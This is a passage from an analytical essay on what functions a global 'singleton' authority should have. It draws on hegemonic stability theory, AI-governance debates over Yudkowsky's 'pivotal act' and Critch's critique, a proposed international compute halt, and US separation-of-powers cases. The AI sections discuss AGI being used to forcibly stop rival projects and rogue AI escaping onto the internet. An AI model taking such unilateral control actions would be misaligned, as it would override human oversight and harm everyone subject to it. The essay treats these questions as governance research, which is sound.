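- "Discounting in crisis", which means giving banks cash in exchange for assets that nobody else will buy during a panic.

The crisis of 1931 shows why he thought discounting mattered. It began in Vienna, a fairly minor financial centre where German banks had deposits. London banks had lent to Germany, and investors who couldn't tell which other banks were in trouble began to fear for all of them. The panic reached Berlin, and then London and New York. A rich and willing lender might have stopped it in Vienna.

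The three functions in the 1973 passage do not include stable exchange rates or the coordination of economic policy, though writers often credit Kindleberger with both. According to Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and International Trade*, Kindleberger added the management of exchange rates and the coordination of domestic monetary policies in a 1981 article, although Mansfield also reads the 1973 book as including some help for weak currencies. Popular accounts combine the two lists. Basis Point Insight's *Prepare For The Global Euro*, for example, attributes the phrase "coordination of macroeconomic policies and exchange rates" to Kindleberger while describing *The World in Depression*, without specifying the edition.

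The difference between the lists would matter in a singleton's mandate. A lender of last resort has little to do between panics, which happen every decade or two. But coordinating monetary policy is continuous work, and a singleton that took it seriously might end up setting interest rates for everybody.

All five items on Kindleberger's list serve one aim, preventing a slump. *The World in Depression, a Money View* (2015) quotes him blaming the slump on "considerable latent instability in the system and the absence of a stabilizer". The items can conflict, since a central bank that hands out cash in a panic may weaken the currency it is supposed to keep steady, but the shared aim can settle that conflict. So by the conflict test, the list describes one function, stabilising the world economy, and several lower-level powers for carrying it out.

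### Gilpin's self-interested ruler

The political scientist Robert Gilpin described a less public-spirited hegemon in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). In his account, a state that has become dominant, usually by winning a great war, makes the rules of the international system and enforces them because they suit it. It also supplies things other states value, such as security, which helps them accept its rule. Over time, the costs of staying dominant outgrow the benefits, while wealth and know-how spread to other states. Eventually a dissatisfied power nearly as strong as the hegemon challenges it, and the winner of another great war makes the next set of rules.

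Kindleberger's hegemon accepts a burden for the sake of the system, while Gilpin's invests in the system and expects a return. Their behavior often looks the same. For example, after 1945 the United States promoted tariff cuts that benefited both its allies and its own exporters.

### One name, two functions

In 1993 the political scientist David Lake argued that writers had been using one name for two theories. Leadership theory, which goes back to Kindleberger, explains how the world economy gets the stability it needs, and treats that stability as a public good that one leading state may have to supply. Hegemony theory explains why trade is sometimes open and sometimes closed. It holds that a dominant state profits from open trade and uses its power to get other states to accept it.

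The tests used earlier for telling functions apart support Lake. A banking panic can spread through a world with no tariffs, which then needs a lender but doesn't need anyone to open a market. If a few calm, solvent countries trade only within their own blocs, a stabiliser has nothing to do, but a hegemon that profits from open trade would still want to break up the blocs. The means also differ, since a central bank can lend to foreigners without being able to open their ports.

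The aims can also conflict. Suppose a country in a slump is running out of foreign currency and could stay solvent by restricting imports for a year. Letting it do so may serve the aim of stability but goes against the aim of openness.

The two are easy to confuse because both theories involve openness. Kindleberger wanted the leading state to keep its *own* market open when foreigners were desperate to sell. Britain did something similar in 1846 when it abolished the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, and gave continental farmers lasting access to British customers. Hegemony theory is about opening *other people's* markets, as Britain did when it forced India into the international economy. A mandate to "maintain an open world economy" would authorise both, although people might welcome access to the leading state's market and fight the forced opening of their own.

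Other divisions in the literature concern who gains from a hegemon's leadership and how it gets states to cooperate. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separates a benevolent strand of the theory, in which everybody gains, from a coercive one. In the coercive strand, as Eichengreen (1987) explains in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, most or all of the gains go to the hegemon, perhaps because it makes smaller states bear the costs. Eichengreen also distinguishes a hegemon that uses carrots, which amount to paying other states to cooperate, from one that uses sticks, which are threats against states that break the rules. A hegemon can threaten states into a system that benefits everyone, or bribe them into one that mostly benefits itself. Neither its methods nor who gains determines what it is trying to do, so a founder can't use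 either distinction to work out how many functions there are.

### Krasner's six periods

The best-known test of the theory, Krasner's *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976), concerns open trade. Krasner assumes that states want income, growth, social stability and political power. A large and advanced state can expect open trade to serve most of these aims. It gains income and customers, and because trade is a small part of its economy, foreign competition disrupts it less. It also gains power, because it can threaten to cut off trade, which would hurt its partners more than itself.

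A few large countries at different levels of development would probably end up with closed trade, because the less developed ones would lose too much by opening up. But Krasner thinks a world of many small, highly developed states would probably be open even without a hegemon.

He measured openness by tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income, and how far trade stayed inside regional blocs. He measured power by comparing the leading states with their nearest competitors on income per head, size of economy, and shares of world trade and investment. The table gives his results since 1820, with the leader's share of world trade as a multiple of the next largest share.

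| Period | Position of the leading state | Trade | Does the theory fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain rising; 2.22 times France's trade share in 1880 | Opening | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Britain slipping in income and size | Closing slightly | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain slipping further; 1.20 times the US share in 1913 | Opening | No |
| 1919–1939 | United States ahead on all four measures; 1.26 times Britain's share in 1928 | Closing, sharply in the 1930s | No |
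| 1945–1960 | United States dominant; 2.15 times Britain's share in 1958 | Opening | Yes |
| 1960 to the mid-1970s | United States slipping; 1.18 times West Germany's share in 1973 | Still open, and trade growing | No |

The theory fits three of the six periods, and the fit is weak in one of those three. Krasner attributes the closure of trade after 1880 to Britain's relative decline. On his own figures, Britain's lead in world trade hardly changed in the 1880s, from 2.22 to 2.17 times the next largest share, and its lead in foreign investment grew. Only its relative income and size clearly fell. Britain's lead in trade collapsed between 1890 and 1913, and for most of that time trade was opening up again.

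The interwar years are the hardest case for the view that dominance produces order. The United States had the strongest economy in the world, yet it raised its tariffs in 1922 and again in 1930, with the Smoot-Hawley Act. Krasner leaves open whether it was strong enough to create an open system, because its lead in trade was 26 per cent, whereas Britain's had been over 100. But American governments hardly tried to create one until 1934, when Congress let the president negotiate tariff cuts. By 1945 the United States had made treaties with 27 countries, which lowered the rates they covered by an average of 44 per cent.

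Krasner attributes the cases that don't fit his theory to delays in changing policy. Policies create groups that depend on them, and those groups defend the policies after the original reasons for them are gone. Free trade enriched the City of London, Britain's financial district, and ruined the farmers who would have opposed it, so Britain stayed open long after its lead had shrunk. In the United States, a century of protection had built up industries that depended on it, and congressional committees settled disputes between them by raising everybody's tariffs. Krasner thinks states change course only after an outside shock, such as a famine, a depression or a war.

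With this amendment the theory can fit all six periods, but it is now hard to refute. If the delay can last for decades and any shock can end it, few sequences of openness and closure would count against the theory. The claim about entrenched groups is more useful because historians can check it by looking at who lobbied for what.

Later writers found similar gaps. In a passage Mansfield quotes, Gilpin himself admitted that the theory could not "demonstrate a close association between power and outcome". He also held that an open economy needs a liberal ideology and common interests as well as a hegemon. *Realism and Postwar US Trade Policy*, a paper from the late 1990s, finds that the United States' position in the world was only weakly linked to how open its trade policy was overall and to which industries it protected.

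Kindleberger was cautious too. In *The 1930s and the 1980s* (1988), he used the growth of economic knowledge as well as American leadership to explain why the world managed its economy better after the Second World War than after the First. The economist Tavlas cites Maurice Obstfeld, who wrote in 2024 that research on the dollar's role in the world had brought Kindleberger's views back to prominence.

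### Why a hegemon may not punish

Eichengreen used a model to test the logic of threatening punishment. Two countries have fixed their currencies to gold, and each can devalue to make its exports cheaper. Devaluing takes output from the other country, but it also disrupts the monetary system, which harms each country in proportion to its size.

Suppose that two countries share a world output of 100. A country that devalues alone takes 6 from the other, and each devaluation costs the world 10. If the countries are equal, one that devalues alone gets 51 and leaves the other with 39. The other country does slightly better by devaluing in return, which leaves both with 40. Each country expects this response, so neither devalues.

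Now suppose one country has 80 of the output and the other has 20. If the small one devalues, it gets 24 and the large one gets 66. If the large one retaliates, it bears most of the loss from the extra disruption and ends up with 64. It does better to accept the devaluation, and the small country, knowing this, goes ahead. The hegemon won't devalue first, because it would lose by doing so, but it can't stop the small country from devaluing. In this model the most stable arrangement is between countries of similar size, nearly the reverse of what the theory predicts.

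These countries play only once, but a hegemon facing a series of small countries might punish the first at a loss to deter the rest. Eichengreen's historical objection is harder to answer. He argues that a hegemon willing to stabilise the system tends to exhaust its ability to do so. After 1945, the United States supplied the world with money by running deficits and promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold. The more dollars they held, the harder that promise was to keep, and in August 1971 the United States withdrew it.

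### Doing without a hegemon

The case for needing a hegemon at all depends on assumptions about free trade, public goods and privileged groups, which Gowa (1989) lists in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*. Each is open to challenge. Free trade may not be a hegemon's best policy, because a very large buyer can use a tariff to push down the prices that foreigners charge. It isn't clearly a public good either, since two countries can lower tariffs for each other and exclude everyone else.

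A group is privileged if one member gains enough from a public good to pay for all of it. Snidal replies that a small group of states may be able to act together when no one state would act alone. Suppose that a stable monetary system costs 12 a year to run and is worth 40 to the world. A hegemon that receives 20 of the 40 will pay the whole cost. If it declines until four countries each receive 10, none of them will pay 12 alone. But any two can pay 6 each and come out 4 ahead, and neither will drop out if the system would then collapse. The two who don't pay come out 10 ahead, though, so each of the four will hope that others volunteer. The weapons treaty between ten states shrank for the same reason, since outsiders did better than members.

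*From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* argues that a few great powers can act as a "group hegemon" only if they have an institution that makes collaboration possible. Without one, they face the usual problems of mistrust, poor information and broken promises.

Keohane went further in *After Hegemony* (1984), arguing that states can keep international institutions going without a hegemon, though he accepted that a hegemon can make them easier to set up. Institutions bring the same governments together repeatedly, show who is cheating and make new agreements easier to negotiate. A government may therefore want to keep an institution that it would never have been willing to create.

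The last period in Krasner's study fits this explanation, because trade stayed open and governments kept negotiating tariff cuts while American power declined. But it fits Krasner's explanation, entrenched interest groups, and Kindleberger's, better-informed economists, equally well, so this one case can't show which of the three is right.

Keohane's argument works best where cheating is visible and the victim can respond, as when a country finds a trading partner subsidising steel. The cooperation he describes, like tit-for-tat, offers little protection where a single defeat could be final. His argument therefore counts against giving a singleton the job of keeping trade open, but it has much less bearing on whether a singleton should block threats.

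### What carries over to a singleton

A singleton would escape some of a hegemon's difficulties. Because it controls taxation, it could deter the small country in Eichengreen's model from devaluing without damaging the monetary system. A fine of 6 would leave the country with 18, less than the 20 it had before devaluing. A singleton could also spread the cost of stabilising the economy over everyone who benefits, whereas a hegemon has to pay more than its share or go without stability. A singleton would also have no outside challenger to take advantage of its mounting costs.

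A singleton could still have challengers inside it, like the fast-growing settlement on Mars. Krasner notes that open trade can slow a hegemon's growth in the long run by giving competitors the knowledge to build their own industries. A singleton that kept trade with Mars open would speed up the settlement's growth, so a mandate to keep trade open would conflict with one to prevent rivals. The singleton would have to either restrict trade to keep its lead or let the settlement catch up, and neither mandate determines which it should choose.

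The United States between the wars shows founders most clearly that a state with the power to do a job may lack the will to do it. It led the world on every measure Krasner used, yet it responded to the worst economic crisis of the century by raising tariffs. A mandate that only *permits* a singleton to lend in a crisis or stop a plague would allow the same failure, so the founders would have to require it to do these things.

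It is unclear whether a minimal singleton should stabilise the economy. Kindleberger thought the jobs on his list were essential and hoped that international institutions "with real authority and sovereignty" would do them, though he considered this the least likely of the good outcomes. But the Great Depression would have met none of the stricter thresholds discussed earlier, because world output never came close to halving and countries could recover and change their policies afterwards. A singleton limited to existential threats and irreversible coordination failures could not have intervened in 1931 unless it judged that the slump would lead to a catastrophic war.

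The founders could leave lending in a panic to central banks, which can arrange it by agreement. Krasner's account of the City of London suggests that if the singleton did the lending instead, borrowers, exporters and banks would come to depend on it and resist any attempt to end it. War and depression forced Britain to change its policies, and the United States took over its role. A singleton that kept a bad lending policy would have no successor to take over, and any crisis severe enough to force a change would hit everyone at once.

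## Can a single intervention replace a standing function?

Some writers on AI have hoped that one very large action could replace a singleton, or at least a lasting one. That depends on whether the job can be finished or is a standing function that somebody has to keep performing. Banks repeatedly need a lender of last resort because panics recur, but a danger that somebody could end for good would not require a permanent agency to hold it off.

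### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky and others call such an action a pivotal act. *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, an explanatory website he contributed to, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for disastrous ones. Dealing continues until an ace or another card that stops the game turns up. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable but not pivotal. A cure for cancer would be an ordinary card, because the dealing would continue.

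The entry deliberately keeps the definition strict. Otherwise, someone studying unemployed lorry drivers could argue that the study might save the world, because unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostility feeds an AI arms race. A commenter on the forum post *Pivotal acts means something specific* thinks the strictness harmfully draws an artificial line between large and small actions and encourages heroics, which are mostly not how people make complex systems safer.

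Arbital's definition of a pivotal act allows work to remain afterward, and its candidates differ in what they leave to be done. One is to copy human researchers into computers and run them faster. If fifty researchers ran 10,000 times as fast, each could do about 190 years of work in a week, but they would still have to solve the problem of making AI safe. Another is a limited AI that prevents anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence, ideally "only temporarily". Arbital lists this as a pivotal act, although preventing something for a period is what a guard does. It classes a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

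In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that someone must perform such an act using artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with at least human ability across the board. He expects that two years after the leading developer can build an AGI capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to do the same. If all the powerful developers hold back, weaker ones will be able to build one later as chips and algorithms improve. Joint restraint therefore only postpones the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere. He concludes that while few developers have AGI, one of them must use it to stop the rest from building an AGI that kills everyone.

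His usual illustration is an AI that destroys all the specialised chips used for AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and that it mildly overestimates the power required. He also denies that there are any "pivotal weak acts", which a harmlessly weak AI could perform and which would still stop the next developer.

In his argument, the act has to prevent somebody else from destroying the world over a short period, "in six months or three years". Destroying every chip might achieve that, but the engineers would still know how to make new ones, and many would want to.

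### When one action is enough

In Bostrom's story of homemade nuclear bombs, a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers an easy way to make them. It closes when a protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to stop the bombs doing unacceptable damage, or when technology regresses so far that nobody can make them. If neither happens, the world is permanently vulnerable. Bostrom calls a world stabilised if it has changed its policing or governance enough to keep a vulnerability from leading to catastrophe. The vulnerability remains, so a stabilised world is safe only while the new arrangements hold.

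A single action can replace ongoing protection if it removes the vulnerability, but not if it only stabilises the world. Diverting an asteroid, for example, permanently ends the threat from that asteroid. A protective technology that needs upkeep can also be enough if other people have their own reasons to maintain it. If cheap air filters stopped every airborne plague, householders would replace them to protect their own health, and a singleton would not have to force them to.

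Closing a vulnerability through regress is less reliable. Bostrom imagines civilisation collapsing until nobody can build a bomb. The survivors would pass down their knowledge of how the bombs worked, and if it were lost, a later generation that took up nuclear physics would rediscover it. To make the regress permanent, somebody would have to hold back science for ever, which would cause permanent stagnation. Arbital's deck has a similar card, a Joker that permanently prevents anyone from drawing an ace. Arbital calls it astronomically significant but "not necessarily good".

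Suppose an intervention removes a dangerous capability that people could rebuild, and that the hazard of its returning is a constant 2 per cent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. The probability that the danger has not returned after t years is then e^(−0.02t), which is about 37 per cent after 50 years and 13.5 per cent after 100. The table compares this with three other arrangements and counts only returns that nobody stops.

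| Arrangement | Chance of no return in 50 years | In 100 years | In 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One act; the hazard stays at 2 per cent | 37% | 13.5% | Almost none |
| One act; the hazard halves every 20 years | 62% | 57% | 56% |
| One act, then a guard that stops nine returns in ten | 90% | 82% | 13.5% |
| One act, then a perfect guard that retires after 50 years | 100% | 37% | Almost none |

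If the hazard stays constant, somebody would have to repeat the intervention about 20 times in 1,000 years and keep watch in between to know when. If the hazard falls quickly enough, one intervention has a better than even chance of lasting for ever, but something has to make the hazard fall, such as better defences or a loss of interest in the dangerous technology.

A temporary guard, like Goertzel's Nanny, which hands over after 200 years, delays the danger only for as long as it serves, unless people use that time to close the vulnerability. A permanent guard isn't a complete answer either, because one that stops nine returns in ten leaves the same chance of a return over 1,000 years as having no guard does over 100.

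The intervention may also raise the hazard, because destroying people's laboratories gives them a reason to rebuild in secret. If their resentment doubled the hazard to 4 per cent, the chance of getting through 50 years would fall from 37 to 13.5 per cent.

### Critch's objections

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) makes a case centred on resentment and fear. He considers a developer that plans to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. He counts any serious violation of property or of the norms of public communication as force, even if nobody gets hurt.

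He argues that much of the harm comes from having the plan. The developer must hire people who are willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and other institutions won't want to work with them. As the team grows, its members will start to suspect one another of disloyalty. Competitors who learn of the plan will fear for their safety, race harder and take more risks. If the team does get a powerful technology first, it will feel pressure to use it before anyone else can put up a defence.

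Critch also finds a gap in the usual argument for such a plan. He accepts that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system, but he denies that the first successful developer therefore has to stop the others. Well before then, it could demonstrate surprising capabilities to neutral and influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation.

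Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, but that AGI developers shouldn't be the ones planning to build them. This capability would have to stay ready for future emergencies, so his proposal in effect replaces a private developer's one-time act with a standing function that someone else performs.

A commenter on the post replied that people who talk about pivotal acts expect most organisations not to share their worry. Telling these people that this is the United Nations' job doesn't help if they can't persuade the United Nations to care. The commenter wrote, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another commenter suspected that most supporters of a pivotal act would concede that it will probably fail, but think regulation is even less likely to work.

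In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), Critch argues that the world may need a drastic change of direction, but that one agent needn't make the whole change. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices physically shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each built parts of it. He thinks a process is safer, because it needn't change the whole world at once, and easier, because it doesn't alarm everybody. He admits that the coordination would be very difficult and that his example needs much more detail.

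In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky asked who would run the devices and monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He thought Critch's plan sounded less frightening than destroying chips only because it was vaguer.

That criticism is fair, but it applies more to the outcome than to the process. An act and a process differ in how many agents bring the change about, and either can leave a standing job behind. The immune system would leave a large one, whoever built it. An exchange among the other commenters suggests that nobody could install it and leave it to run without maintenance. Imprecise detectors would either shut down masses of harmless computers or let rogue systems through. To be precise and stay precise as AI changed, the detectors would need constant updates, and every update would give an attacker a possible way in. Otherwise, the designers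 would have to get this very difficult task right at the start and never need to correct it.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, made the longest reply. He welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to making pivotal acts unmentionable, because humanity might need one. He argued that extra steps and actors make a plan harder to check and could slow down a careful project when it has the least time. He also distinguished a plan that is less likely to *cause* a disaster from one that is less likely to be *followed* by a disaster. His example was the American drug regulator's ban on COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented whatever harm faulty tests would have done but caused much more harm through the lack of testing.

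Bensinger's favourite pivotal act is to use an AGI to help make software copies of the best human thinkers, who would then monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. Making the copies is a single act, but the monitoring and intervention would continue until somebody removed the danger they were watching for.

He estimated that if anything saves the future, there is about a 2 to 5 per cent chance that it will be a process. The commenter arguing against him gave planned pivotal acts the same range. Neither had data. They disagreed mainly about whether AI ability will jump suddenly, leaving no time for a process, or grow smoothly enough for many small changes to add up. Critch's warning about racing and distrust holds in both cases, but if AI ability does jump, a developer might reasonably decide that the alternatives to a pivotal act are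 worse.

### An agreement with exit conditions

MIRI's technical governance team has proposed a human institution to prevent the same catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, first circulated in 2025, conference version 2026) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. The two countries would be the first members of the agreement's Executive Council, and each could make its own checks on the other.

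The halt would work mainly by limiting the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, or about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, and the agreement would allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

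To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip, outside monitored facilities (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025). The coalition would also restrict research that advances general AI or makes cheating harder to detect. If a country went ahead anyway, the coalition would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project.

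The research restrictions show why a ban that the coalition adopted and then left alone would fail. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² after a little over four years, few enough that anybody could train it without approval. A single invention can speed this up. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, equaled about two years of ordinary progress. The coalition would therefore have to keep revising the limits, stop the research that undermines them, or do both.

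They also considered scrapping the existing chips and the factories that make them, which is closer to a one-time act. A country that wanted to break the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but with the chips still in place it might get a dangerous system quickly. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI safely. Scrapping them would have made a guard's work easier, but a guard would still have been needed.

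The proposed halt has no fixed end date. It would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. The conditions for lifting it might include these:

- a strong research field with a record, over several years, of solving problems in aligning AI with human intentions;
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology;
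- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution.

The alignment conditions describe a problem that people might solve once. Controls and a monitored project are standing functions, so meeting the conditions that require them would replace one standing function with another. That may be the right arrangement, but it would not end the need for a standing function, as a pivotal act is supposed to.

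An intervention that ends on a fixed date may end while the danger is as great as ever, while one that ends only when a condition is met may never end, particularly if whoever runs it also judges whether the condition has been met. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a forum post, warns that a pause governments meant to be temporary could become permanent. It also reports that MacAskill has suggested a pause of perhaps a million years, and that Bostrom once calculated that a delay of more than ten million years might be worthwhile if it cut existential risk by one percentage point.

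Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarian governments could abuse the agreement, though they think the present course carries a greater risk of such abuse. They expect the main threats to the agreement to come from countries that don't join and from secret projects run by member states. They also concede that governments lacked the will to adopt it at the time of writing, and they propose introducing it in stages.

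The agreement would not create a singleton, since either of its two leading members could withdraw. A halt under the agreement would therefore be easier to end than one a singleton imposed, whether the halt was good or bad.

### Which of the four jobs could anyone finish?

The table separates the parts of each function that one intervention could complete from the parts that would remain.

| Function | What one intervention could finish | What would remain |
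|---|---|---|
| Threat-blocking | Removing one particular danger, if nobody can bring it back | Looking out for new dangers as long as people keep inventing things |
| Rival prevention | Making a known rival permanently unable or unwilling to overrule the singleton | Looking out for new rivals, including internal ones |
| Self-defence | Nothing, short of dissolving the agency | Repairs, security and protecting the agency's rules |
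| Coordination | Choosing a convention that nobody gains by breaking, or dividing up something unclaimed | Catching cheats wherever cheating pays |

Threat-blocking is the function most likely to need only one intervention when a mandate names a particular threat. A mandate to "prevent existential catastrophes" requires continuing work for as long as invention continues, because each new technology may open a new vulnerability.

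Within the coordination function, a single intervention can establish a convention, but a prisoner's dilemma needs continuing enforcement. Once a singleton had assigned radio frequencies, it would have no more to do until new stations appeared. It would have to enforce a disarmament treaty for as long as either side could gain by breaking it. Allotting shares in the galaxy would take one decision, but the singleton would have to police them permanently.

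A singleton could finish preventing rivals in one step if, as Bostrom suggests for space colonists, it could give every colonist a lasting desire to obey its basic laws. The desire would have to survive in every descendant and in every new kind of mind the colonists created. If it had a small chance of failing each year, the first row of the table of hazards would apply again.

The pivotal act that Yudkowsky describes looks like rival prevention while it is under way, because it stops other developers. Threat-blocking and rival prevention would lead to different behavior once people had learned to build AGI safely and could prevent its misuse. A threat-blocking guard would then let other developers go ahead, while a rival-preventing guard would keep stopping them, however safe their systems were.

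Self-defence can't be completed while the singleton exists, since there is always something left to protect. Founders who want a singleton that can finish its work should therefore authorise self-defence only as a means to the other functions, so that it ends when they do.

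## Has constitutional law managed to tell the functions of government apart?

If founders authorised self-defence only as a means to a singleton's other functions, someone would have to judge whether a particular arrest or raid served one of those functions. Constitutional lawyers have faced a similar task for more than three hundred years. The separation of powers doctrine holds that governing consists of a few distinct functions and that different people should perform them, so judges often have to decide which function an official was performing.

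### From Locke to Madison

The English philosopher John Locke listed three powers in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). The legislative power decides how to use the community's force. The executive power carries out the laws at home. The federative power covers war, peace, alliances and other dealings with outsiders. Making laws takes little time, but laws need constant execution, so Locke thought the executive must always exist while the legislature need not. He also thought that people who both made and executed the laws would be tempted to exempt themselves, so he wanted lawmakers to disperse when they had finished and live under the laws they had passed.

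Locke calls the executive power and the federative power, which covers foreign affairs, "really distinct in themselves". Officials dealing with subjects can follow laws laid down in advance, but nobody can write such laws for what foreigners will do, so a government has to rely on the prudence of whoever is in charge. Locke still thinks the two powers are "hardly to be separated", because both use the force of the whole community, and putting that force under two commanders would sooner or later cause "disorder and ruin". So two functions can be distinct and still belong in the same hands when they share a lower-level power that nobody can safely divide.

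Montesquieu, in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), also lists three powers, but only some of them match Locke's. He keeps lawmaking. The power he first describes as executive is mostly Locke's federative power: making war and peace, exchanging ambassadors and preventing invasions. His third power is judging, which means punishing criminals and settling disputes between individuals, and Locke had not listed it separately. Montesquieu's first description has no clear place for other ways of enforcing the law at home, which Locke called executive.

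James Madison, who helped to design the United States Constitution, used Montesquieu's three names for the functions of government. In *Federalist* 37 (1788), an essay urging Americans to adopt the Constitution, he admitted that nobody had yet managed to "discriminate and define, with sufficient certainty" the legislative, executive and judicial provinces. He compared the problem to finding the exact line between plants and animals, and blamed the subject itself, the limits of human understanding and the vagueness of words. He expected particular cases to settle the meaning of new laws.

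In *Federalist* 51, Madison proposed keeping the powers apart by giving the people in each branch the means to resist the other two and a personal motive for doing so, rather than by relying on definitions. A president with a veto, for example, can protect his office from Congress without first proving that Congress has stepped outside the legislative function.

### The man Congress wanted to deport

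The difficulty Madison described arose in the Supreme Court case *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha came from Kenya to the United States as a student, and after Kenya's independence and a change in British law he was in effect stateless, according to Teaching American History's *INS v. Chadha*. When his visa expired, the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) began to deport him, but it suspended the deportation because leaving would cause him hardship. A statute allowed either house of Congress to overrule such a suspension by its own resolution. In 1975 the House of Representatives overruled the suspensions of Chadha and five other people, on the ground that they didn't meet the statute's hardship test.

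Chief Justice Burger, writing for the majority, called the House's act legislative because it changed the legal rights of people outside Congress. Without it, Chadha could have stayed in the United States. A legislative act must pass both houses and go to the president for signature or veto, so the House's resolution was void.

Justice Powell agreed that the resolution was void but called it a judicial act. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1983), he reasoned that the House had determined that six specific people failed to meet the statutory criteria, rather than passing a general rule. In his view, a legislature that does this is holding a trial without the safeguards of one. In the same case, he repeated Madison's point that the Constitution doesn't establish three branches with precisely defined boundaries.

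The justices treated the INS's suspension of Chadha's deportation as executive, but their reasons for classifying the House's veto seem to apply to the suspension too. Burger called the veto legislative because it changed Chadha's rights, and the suspension also changed them. Powell called the veto judicial because it applied statutory criteria to one man, as the suspension did. Burger answered that an official who acts within limits set by a statute is executing it, however much his decision resembles lawmaking. Justice White, dissenting, pointed out that the House's veto also rested on a statute, which both houses had passed and a president had signed.

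The justices used three different criteria. Burger classified the resolution by its effect and the suspension by the source of the official's authority, while Powell classified the resolution by its form, a ruling on named people. As with Anscombe's man at the pump, the same act could fit more than one description. Chadha could stay whichever label the Court chose, but the choice affected many other people. Congress had written nearly 300 legislative vetoes over 50 years, and Burger's reasoning threatened all of them. Powell's would have ended only those that judged particular people, without deciding on vetoes of general regulations.

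Three years later, in *Bowsher v. Synar*, the Court considered an official who answered to Congress and was assigned to calculate automatic budget cuts. The majority struck down the arrangement because his work was executive, while Justice Stevens agreed with the result because he thought the work was legislative. Stevens wrote that a function "like a chameleon, will often take on the aspect of the office" that performs it. If that is right, a judge can't tell from the function itself whether the correct office is performing it.

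### Almost legislative, almost judicial

The longest American dispute of this kind concerns the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914 to stop unfair methods of competition. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner who opposed his policies, without giving any of those reasons. Humphrey died soon after, and his executor sued for his back pay.

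In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court held that a president may dismiss the officials who execute the laws for him. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices unanimously decided that Humphrey had not been one of these officials. They reasoned that the FTC acted "quasi-legislatively" when it filled in the details of "unfair methods of competition", helped the legislature when it investigated and reported to Congress, and helped the judges when it advised a court on remedies. The Court concluded that the commission had no part in the executive power and that Congress could protect its members from dismissal.

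The word "quasi" let the Court keep three categories while admitting that the FTC didn't fit them. In 1952 Justice Jackson called the word "a smooth cover which we draw over our confusion". The legal scholar Peter Strauss wrote in 1984 that only "blind feats of definition" could make investigating and prosecuting companies anything other than executive work. Yet Congress liked the ruling and went on to create many more agencies whose members were protected from removal.

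*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) concerned a prosecutor whom Congress had made independent so that she could investigate senior members of the government. Prosecution is clearly an executive function, so her protection from removal would have been unconstitutional under the old categories. Seven justices upheld it. They said that the answer could not depend on "rigid categories", at least for lesser officials, and asked instead whether the protection interfered too much with the president's ability to do his own job. They added that the FTC's powers in 1935 would now be considered at least partly executive.

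The Supreme Court returned to these categories in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), after President Trump dismissed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter because her service didn't fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June, six justices upheld the dismissal and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that the FTC's powers to make binding rules, decide cases against companies in its own proceedings and sue in court were all executive, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it".

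The Supreme Court described much the same FTC powers as not executive at all in 1935, executive to some degree in 1988, and fully executive in 2026. The 2026 majority held that the FTC was already exercising executive power in 1935. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, noted that the agency could investigate, make rules and bring enforcement actions even then, and considered the powers it gained later marginal.

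Even the justices in the majority described the agencies' powers differently. Justice Gorsuch joined Roberts's opinion in full, but wrote separately that Congress had given such agencies "vast legislative and judicial powers", which the president can now effectively exercise. One could reconcile the two opinions by treating the boundary between making and executing a law as a matter of degree, so that an agency executes a law when the law gives it real guidance and makes law when Congress tells it little more than to forbid whatever is unfair.

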